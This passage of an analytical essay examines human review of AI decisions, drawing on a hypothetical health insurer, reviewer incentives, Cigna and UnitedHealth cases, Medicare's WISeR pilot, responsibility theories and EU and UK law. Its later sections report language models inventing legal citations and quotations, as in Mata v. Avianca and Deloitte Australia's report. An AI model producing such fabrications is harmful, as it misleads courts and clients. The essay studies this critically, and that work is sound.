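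AI is still part of the reason for the change. In an internal survey in April 2026, reported by 华尔街见闻, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes co-founder Jack Clark, who says the company wants more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The headline overstates the change, since junior engineers still make up 9% of technical hires. According to Wilmers and colleagues, hiring managers also now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise. In other words, they want people who can oversee. But most people who have that judgement today acquired it by writing code, and some of Anthropic's engineers worry about losing the understanding that comes from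 it.

Hochstein concludes that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because hiring only experienced people saves it the cost of training junior ones, while the shortage comes years later and affects everybody. Other American companies that adopted generative AI have also cut junior employment, mostly by hiring fewer junior people.

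The insurer could train its own reviewers at modest cost. Suppose each of the five stays for 20 years, so that one leaves every four years, and a beginner needs four years of deciding requests to become a good reviewer. The insurer then needs one trainee at any time. At 20 minutes a request, the trainee would decide 21 of the day's 1,000 requests from scratch, and an experienced colleague would correct them. If the insurer went without a trainee to save the salary, it would notice no difference for the first four years, but after eight years two of its five reviewers would never have decided a request without the AI.

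Trainees don't have to avoid AI altogether. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on elite competition rosters. One explanation is that these competitions test people without AI, so they select those who used it to practise and exclude those who used it instead of practising. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests letting trainees use AI once they can pass a test without it.

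### Which skills can safely lapse

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few people who use a calculator can work out a square root on paper, and almost none need to. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside normal lessons generally did better on pen-and-paper tests, though ten-year-olds were an exception. Margondai and colleagues think such evidence from earlier technologies should count for a lot, because the only field evidence of skill loss from AI is one contested study. They also point out that a person may be more capable with AI than before, even if they are less capable without it.

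A skill can safely lapse if nobody needs it to notice that the tool is wrong, or to cope until the tool works again. Bainbridge accepts a version of the second condition. If a plant can shut down cheaply and simply, it should do so automatically, and its operators don't need to know how to rescue it. Pilots do need to know how to recover an aircraft, because it can't stop in flight.

Noticing an error often requires only part of the skill needed to do the task by hand. Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 on a calculator and reads 24,960 should see that the answer is about ten times too big, because 50 times 50 is 2,500. They can forget long multiplication, but they still need to be able to estimate.

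By this test, the insurer's reviewers can forget how to lay out a letter or look up a policy clause number, because a program can check both. They still need to be able to decide whether physiotherapy has failed, because no program can check that decision and a patient might not appeal it. If the AI system broke down for a day, most requests could wait, but somebody would have to decide the urgent ones. The insurer may need only a few people who can do this well. One of them should be the clinician who decides the weekly sample, which also gives that clinician regular practice.

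## Reviewers rewarded for fast approval

With 24 skilled reviewers, the insurer would have enough time and knowledge to check every letter carefully, but the reviewers would still need a reason to do it. A careful check takes ten minutes and a skim about two, so a reviewer who skims gets through more letters, including AI-suggested denials that nobody has examined properly.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

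Take a reviewer who cares only about their own time. A careful check pays off for them when:

AI error rate × catch rate × chance that a miss is traced × penalty > extra time for checking

A miss is traced if somebody discovers the wrong letter and connects it to the reviewer who approved it. Suppose that 3% of letters are wrong, a careful check catches 80% of those, and the insurer traces one miss in ten. Each traced miss costs the reviewer 600 minutes of explanations and retraining. A check then saves the reviewer 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 600 = 1.4 minutes on average and takes 8 extra minutes, so the reviewer skips it. (Skimming catches a few errors too, which lowers the saving to about 1.2 minutes.)

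The same check is worth far more to patients. If a wrongful denial causes 5,000 minutes of harm, checking a denial prevents 0.03 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 120 minutes of harm on average.

The insurer would have to trace about 56% of misses to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If it still traced only 10%, the penalty for one letter would have to be about 3,300 minutes, or eight working days. A penalty that large would give reviewers a strong reason to hide their mistakes.

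A more accurate AI makes the problem worse:

| AI error rate | Harm prevented by checking a denial | Reviewer's saving if 10% of misses are traced | Reviewer's saving if all are traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 1% | 40 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 0.2% | 8 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 1 minute |

It makes sense for reviewers to check somewhat less when there are fewer errors to find. But checking a denial is worth the 8 minutes it takes until the error rate falls to 0.2%. Reviewers lose their own reason to check much earlier, when the rate falls below about 1.7%, even if the insurer traces every missed error.

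The model leaves out professional pride, duty and sympathy for patients, which lead many people to check anyway, but it gives a rough idea of how strong these motives have to be. At a 3% error rate, a reviewer spends about 333 extra minutes checking per error caught and avoids an expected penalty of 60 minutes. The reviewer must therefore care enough to give up the other 273 minutes, or about four and a half hours. Many nurses would give that much time to spare a patient a wrongful denial, but at a 1% error rate they would have to give nearly 16 hours.

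### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua makes a similar argument about recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the paper's mathematical model, a recruiter can accept an AI's recommendation or make the effort to investigate, and investigates only if the recommendation leaves enough doubt. Decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the recruiter always investigates, or if the AI never errs. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes accepts a wrong recommendation, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. This result is strongest if investigating always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua assumed to keep the mathematics simple.

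To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI of a certain accuracy, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the results cover the other 32 for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

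| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. The one-point difference in their accuracy could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI did better only on a scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, and that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

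Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work longer, not that good AI made them inattentive, as the title suggests. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better by simply following it. Even those who knew their AI was almost never wrong got about 15% of decisions wrong. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions described the better AI in warmer terms as well as giving it a higher percentage. Collins is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

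Reduced effort is also one possible reason why Merali's participants finished faster with newer models without doing better work.

Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get the best combined performance from a worse AI, but choosing a worse AI would be a mistake at the insurer. If one miss in ten is traced, the AI's error rate would have to reach about 17% before a self-interested reviewer started to check. After careful checks, 3.3% of letters would still be wrong, more than if nobody checked the present AI.

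### Cigna's batches and UnitedHealth's target

In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna had a system, PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, repeats a former Cigna doctor's statement that "We literally click and submit." Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes checking each claim.

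Cigna members have sued the company, accusing it of failing to review claims properly, and Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If the task is only to compare codes, a program can do it and the doctor's click adds nothing. But rejecting a claim on medical grounds implies that somebody made a medical judgement, which is hard to do in 1.2 seconds.

Few such decisions come back to the person who made them. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee, which had asked Cigna for documents, cited figures for the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. According to those figures, members appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. If the refusals that nobody appealed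 were wrong as often, appeals would reveal only a fifth of the errors, well short of the 56% in the model. The real share may be higher, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. The company would still have to trace each error found on appeal to the doctor who made it.

UnitedHealth, another American insurer, reportedly pressed staff to agree with an algorithm. Its nH Predict tool projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. According to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projection. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as "a guide".

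If a patient's projected stay is 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who allowed that patient one extra day would miss it. If it applied to the average, the employee would have to offset extra days for one patient with shorter stays for others. Either way, the goal penalises overrides as well as slow work, so even an employee who noticed an error without any effort would have a reason not to correct it.

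Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents sought in six of seven disputed categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The parties were still gathering evidence in September, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The documents could help establish what employees risked by departing from the projection, though the order to produce them isn't a finding that the allegations are true.

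### When the quickest answer is yes

Pressure for speed favours whichever answer takes less work. With PxDx, the easier answer was rejection. Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners with less time grant more patents, and one likely reason is that refusing an application means finding grounds and writing them down.

Code review has the same bias towards approval. Suppose a company expects each programmer to ship ten changes a week and review ten of a colleague's. With an agent's help, a change takes three hours to make. A proper review takes 45 minutes and a skim takes five. Reviewing all ten properly takes seven and a half hours a week and skimming them takes less than one, so a programmer who skims has time to make two more changes.

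The programmer also has social reasons to approve. An objection starts a discussion with a colleague who may review the programmer's own work next week. If a fault appears months later, the first questions usually go to the code's author rather than its reviewer, because the project's history shows who wrote each line.

These figures are invented, but companies do count shipped changes, as Anthropic did when it made the case for auto mode. A company could count a change only after it had run for a month without a serious fault, and record any fault against both the author and the reviewer. This would give reviewers more reason to check changes, but it might also lead both to describe serious faults as minor.

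### How Medicare pays for refusals

The WISeR pilot pays its contractors in a way that gives them an incentive to refuse coverage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, started the pilot in six states in January 2026. The contractors are private companies that use AI and clinicians to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment.

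Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the companies earn nothing for approving an advance request but are paid for each refusal that stands. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on the refused treatment in the region and subtracts a discount for savings that earlier reviews would have made anyway. The company receives 25% of the rest, adjusted for its quality score.

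Suppose the average spending is $4,000 and the discount is 10%. The company earns $900 for a refusal with a good quality score and $810 with the worst score, because the adjustment can't reduce the payment by more than 10%. A company with the worst score could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more refusals that aren't overturned.

CMS argues in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the scheme discourages improper refusals. Before the company refuses a request for failing Medicare's coverage criteria, an appropriately licensed clinician must review it. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company bears the cost of handling each resubmission and loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company for poor performance.

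These rules make careless refusals less profitable. But if a request in the example has an even chance of eventually succeeding, refusing it still earns the company $450 on average before costs, while approving it earns nothing. The company also keeps the full $900 for a wrongful refusal if the patient gives up. Appealing is difficult because the doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. Resubmitting is easier but still takes work.

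The clinician's review could be an effective safeguard or a quick sign-off. CMS pays the company, so the clinician's incentives depend on the employer. A company that wanted independent judgement could pay its clinicians a salary that didn't depend on how many requests they refused.

Early figures are worrying but don't show how many refusals were wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records, found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS had chosen treatments it considered prone to waste, so it intended some increase in refusals. In Texas, the companies initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in EFF's complaint and summarised by the American Academy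 of Sleep Medicine (AASM). More than half of the initial refusals therefore became approvals, though some doctors may have supplied missing documents in the meantime.

The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Congress could still stop the pilot through the next spending bill, since current funding expires on 11 December.

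### Delays are easier to see than prevented errors

CMS noticed delays in WISeR within weeks. Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in New Jersey, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona, and Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline to open its website for requests in Ohio. CMS questioned the pattern of refusals only in its letter to Virtix, which it wrote after several complaints from doctors and hospitals.

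Late letters are easier to count than wrongful refusals, and the insurer's reviewers face the same imbalance. Suppose a reviewer opens the hip patient's scanned letter, phones the physiotherapist, learns that the treatment failed and approves the operation a day late. The insurer records the delay under the reviewer's name, and the patient never learns that a denial almost went out. A colleague who had approved the AI's denial would have finished on time.

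Recording overrides helps only a little, because a manager can see that the reviewer disagreed with the AI but not whether the reviewer was right. If most of the AI's suggestions are correct, the manager may even assume that a reviewer with many overrides is careless.

Managers are right to measure delays, which can hurt patients too. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. But penalizing reviewers for delay without crediting them for the errors they prevent is a mistake.

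### Rewards for checking, and how people could game them

The insurer could pay reviewers for catching errors. On the figures above, a credit worth 273 minutes of pay for each catch would make careful checking financially worthwhile. But if the insurer paid for every override, reviewers could earn money by rejecting letters without reading them. It should pay only after a clinician who has seen neither answer reaches the same decision as the reviewer.

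The insurer would also need a small penalty for wrong overrides. A reviewer who rejects letters at random is right 3% of the time and would gain about 8 minutes per rejection. Deducting 9 minutes for each wrong override removes that gain. The penalty would hardly discourage honest doubts, because a reviewer who thought a letter had a 10% chance of being wrong would still gain about 19 minutes on average by rejecting it.

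Confirming overrides takes a lot of clinicians' time. If reviewers caught 24 of the day's 30 errors and, at Chloe's false alarm rate, wrongly rejected 68 sound letters, clinicians would have 92 cases to decide. At 20 minutes each, those cases would occupy more than four clinicians all day. The insurer could have clinicians check only a random quarter of the overrides and multiply the credit and the charge by four, but reviewers' pay would then depend more on luck.

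Paying reviewers for each error they catch also gives them a reason not to report recurring faults. A reviewer who knows that the AI can't read scanned letters could catch the same error every week and be paid each time. The insurer should therefore pay more for the first report of a fault than a reviewer could expect to earn by staying quiet about it, and stop paying for repeat catches once someone has reported it.

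A protected right to refuse would let reviewers hold a letter or reject the AI's suggestion without hurting their performance figures. Some would use it to avoid difficult cases. The insurer could limit this by requiring reviewers to name the missing document or unanswered question, and by passing the case to a colleague if it is still open after two days. Urgent cases would need to move sooner.

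The insurer should also abolish individual speed quotas, but it still has to measure time, because without any limit reviewers could let requests wait for weeks. It could hold the whole team responsible for the processing time in its revised objective, which includes appeals. A team target makes it easier for one person to leave the work to others, so managers would still have to look into unusually slow work. Requiring at least ten minutes for each letter would be a poor substitute, because a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else.

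All of these measures would work better if the insurer traced more of the errors that reviewers miss. It would cost too much to decide more than half of all letters again, but the insurer could plant known errors among them for less. There is little direct evidence on which combination of rewards works best. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep recruiters attentive, but the experiment didn't vary the bonus.

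Changing reviewers' rewards will achieve little if their employer profits from refusals. CMS could pay WISeR companies the same for an approval as for a refusal, but a fixed fee per case would still reward haste. CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, which removes the profit from refusing but gives them less reason to keep costs down.

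## Who is accountable, and what the law requires

Suppose the insurer keeps its current rewards, and a reviewer approves the AI system's denial of the hip operation. The patient, who had in fact completed the physiotherapy without success, falls on the stairs while waiting and breaks a wrist. The question "Who is responsible?" has at least four meanings, with different answers.

- Causal responsibility belongs to everyone whose contribution made a difference. The hospital sent a scan instead of a text file, an engineer left a known fault in the software, and the reviewer clicked "approve".
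- Accountability, the duty to explain and to bear the consequences, falls on the insurer, because the patient bought cover from it.
- Blame is a judgement that someone did worse than others could fairly expect. The engineer, who knew that the software reported unreadable scans as missing documents, may deserve some. A reviewer who had never heard of the fault may deserve none.
- Legal liability is what a court can enforce, such as payment for the operation and the wrist.

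A company can be liable for an AI system's output even when no person reviewed it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

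### "A person approved it, so that person is answerable"

When a person did approve the output, many people find it natural to hold that person answerable. Written out, the argument is:

1. The letter would not have gone out without the reviewer's approval.
2. The reviewer could have withheld approval.
3. Someone who could have stopped a harmful act and let it go ahead is answerable for it.
4. So the reviewer is answerable for the denial.

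The second step of the argument is the weak one. The reviewer's screen had a "reject" button, but concluding that the reviewer is to blame for not using it requires four more premises.

The first is knowledge. The reviewer must have known that the denial was wrong, or have been at fault for not knowing. *Un avocat a été sanctionné pour avoir présenté un faux témoignage* describes how New Mexico's Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 for a murder appeal brief that relied on testimony ChatGPT had invented. Aarons said he hadn't known that AI could make up facts, but lawyers have a duty to know whether the testimony in their briefs exists. The insurer's reviewer, by contrast, relied on a summary that the employer had supplied for the purpose, and nobody had mentioned the problem with scans.

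The second premise is that reviewers have enough time. This is false at the insurer, where a careful check takes 10 minutes and reviewers have 2.1 minutes. The third is that reviewers have the authority to override the AI. They have little authority in practice if every override counts against a target, as reportedly happened to UnitedHealth's staff.

Finally, the reviewer needs a real alternative to approving letters without checking them carefully. If all five reviewers refused to do so, 790 letters would be waiting at the end of the first day, some of them about urgent treatment. The reviewers would be choosing between harming patients through delays and harming them through missed errors, and the insurer created that choice by deciding how many reviewers to employ.

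eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* reports a similar list from the legal writer Jerry Lawson, who adds that reviewers must be able to see the system's sources and assumptions. Without such conditions, Lawson writes, a human in the loop is "more like a liability arrangement".

Even when the premises fail, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that the insurer can ask the reviewer to explain the approval. "I had two minutes, and the summary said there was no physiotherapy" is a good explanation, and it points the insurer to the people who set the staffing and maintain the software. If the insurer simply blames the reviewer, it may never reach those people.

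### Matthias's responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody further up the chain deserves blame either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this will be the case with machines that learn. Ordinarily the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does, because they know how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways neither could have predicted, so they lack the knowledge and control that would make it fair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

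One objection is that people can predict how often a system will fail without predicting when. The insurer doesn't know which letters will be wrong tomorrow, but it knows there will be about 30. It chose to run that risk with other people's treatment and can answer for the choice. A defender of Matthias could reply that the patient wants somebody to answer for this particular denial, and that nobody did anything wrong if the risk was reasonable and everyone was careful.

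That reply may be right about blame, but blame is only one part of responsibility. Daniel Tigard makes a broader version of this point in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). The insurer can still explain the denial, pay for the operation and repair the software, even if nobody was at fault. An engineer also knew about the scans, so the hip case isn't a true gap. Matthias's argument is more plausible for an agent that takes a harmful step nobody had thought to forbid.

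### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that the wrong person would be blamed for a system's failure than that nobody would be. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation.

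One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators who had misread the situation.

Elish also discusses a case that is harder to judge, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to deal with complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

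The case shows a limitation of Elish's idea. To say that someone took too much of the blame, you need to know how much they deserved, and the concept doesn't include a standard for that. The four premises can help. The driver knew the car was experimental, had a brake pedal and could have put the phone away, so some blame was fair. But only the driver faced criminal charges, which looks like a crumple zone. By contrast, a reviewer with two minutes and a misleading summary fits Elish's description almost exactly.

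### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for people to remain in control of a machine that acts by itself. Their examples were mainly weapons and self-driving cars.

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
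- Tracing: it must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The insurer meets neither the tracking nor the tracing condition. The decision on the hip request should have depended on whether physiotherapy had worked, but it depended on whether the software could read a file, so the system did not track the right reason. Tracing fails because no single person both understood the fault and accepted responsibility for patients. The engineer understood the fault but didn't regard patients' treatment as part of the job, while the reviewer accepted responsibility for patients but didn't know about the fault.

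A system could meet both conditions without anyone approving each case, and it can fail both even when a person reviews every letter. On this account, the design of the whole process therefore matters more than the final approval.

A serious difficulty is whose reasons the system should track. A system could perfectly track the reasons of an insurer that wants lower costs rather than those of a patient who wants an operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they mean relevant *moral* reasons, which excludes saving money by refusing cover that a patient has paid for. But people still have to agree on which reasons are relevant, much as they had to agree on the insurer's objective.

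Tracing is also open to abuse. A company could train one executive, have them sign a statement accepting responsibility and claim to have met the condition. The natural answer is to require that the executive be able to change the system as well as understand it. That again requires authority, time and a real alternative, but an executive is much more likely to have them.

### Invented citations, a refund and an overloaded reviewer

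The best-documented cases of people answering for AI output involve lawyers who filed invented citations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The total was 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

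The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth-quarter figure is 117 so far, which exaggerates the drop because the quarter isn't over. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database can't show how many invented citations judges missed.

The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague had signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Charlotin notes that the judge punished the lawyers both for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the citations after the court questioned them. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that evasive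 answers also counted against the lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*, whom a federal appeals court fined $2,500.

Penalties can go well beyond these fines. A lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations was ordered to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such award by any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* that the European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer over an error-filled submission.

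Judges often base these penalties on the lawyer's signature. "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature," a Texas judge told one lawyer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025). The argument from approval mostly works here, because lawyers have had ample opportunity since 2023 to learn that AI invents cases. They can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists, and they are free to delete any citation or file a shorter brief. Lawson's "liability arrangement" therefore describes the insurer's reviewers better than it describes most of these lawyers, though a junior lawyer with an impossible workload would be closer to the reviewers.

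Courts also seem to take people's roles into account. New York judges have not imposed big fines on people who file the same kind of false citation while representing themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). One litigant said he lacked access to specialised legal resources because he had no lawyer.

In court, the other side's lawyer gains by finding a false citation, while a patient rarely has anyone with that motive reading the insurer's denial letter. But even courts struggle with errors that a search can't reveal, because it is much harder to prove that a lawyer did no analysis than that a cited case doesn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that a lawyer had signed but that showed no evidence of the lawyer's own analysis.

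In 2025, Deloitte Australia answered as a firm, rather than through an individual, for errors in a report to the Australian government. The government had paid it about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

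Deloitte was the right party to pay, since it decided who would check the report and how long they would have. But refunding part of the fee compensates the client without explaining how the errors got through the firm's review. The department had also accepted and published the report, so it owed the public an explanation of its own checks.

The overloaded reviewer is the hardest of these cases. Suppose the insurer's reviewer follows every rule, spends the expected two minutes on the hip request and approves the denial. The reviewer helped cause the harm and owes an explanation, but deserves little blame for missing a document that the system hid. But if the approval screen read "I have examined the patient's full record" and the reviewer clicked it anyway, the reviewer would be making a false statement, even if everyone in the office did the same. An employer who writes that statement and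 allows only two minutes for the review is more at fault than the person who clicks.

### What the employer, the developer and the reviewer owe

The employer has the most responsibility, because it decides how many letters go out, how many people check them and what happens to someone who objects. It should give reviewers the time and authority that its description of the review implies, or describe the review honestly. It should also answer to patients itself rather than give them a reviewer's name. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinise what machines recommend. Their perspective article does not measure how often this happens, but the insurer would be a good example.

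Developers know things about their systems that nobody else can easily find out. The maker of the insurer's system owes the insurer a plain account of known faults, including the one with scans, and software that marks a file it can't read as "unreadable" rather than "missing". It must also warn customers promptly when an update changes how the system fails. A developer can't know how many reviewers each customer employs, so it is less accountable when they run out of time, unless its sales staff promised that two minutes would be enough.

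Reviewers have a duty to judge honestly what they have examined and to say clearly what they haven't. If they see that a letter is wrong, they must not approve it to meet a target. If they can't do the job in the time allowed, they should say so. Once a reviewer has reported the overload in writing, the manager who received the report has much more to explain than the reviewer does. These duties are modest because employees shouldn't have to absorb the failures of a badly designed process by working unpaid evenings.

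### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act splits similar duties between "providers", who develop a system, and "deployers", who use it. Three of its articles concern the skills and powers of the people involved.

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general online course might be enough, although there is little evidence that such courses help people catch errors.

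Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and is mainly about design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It also argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the insurer's case, reviewers would still have only two minutes even if they were fully aware of the bias.

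The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" might include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines.

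Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030.

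The rules for high-risk systems might not apply to the insurer even after 2027. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it doesn't list decisions on a customer's request for treatment, so a private insurer could argue that its system isn't high-risk.

### When a score is already a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives the patient more rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Rules for health data are stricter, so a health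 insurer would normally need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest to automate such a decision.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who has no effect on the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrets, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

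The court reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score, that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and that the score significantly affected the woman. On the last point, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the court warned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

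On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. If the insurer's reviewers accept nearly every suggested denial, a patient could argue that the suggestion is the decision. The argument is reasonable but untested on these facts, because SCHUFA involved two companies and the insurer is a single company. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because careful reviewers would accept 97% of suggestions if 97% were right.

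Guidelines that European data protection regulators issued before the ruling deal more directly with the reviewer. They require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Britain has since put a similar idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act otherwise relaxes the old rule by allowing significant decisions to be made without a person in more cases, as long as those affected can learn about the decisions, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps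 tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### California's two approaches

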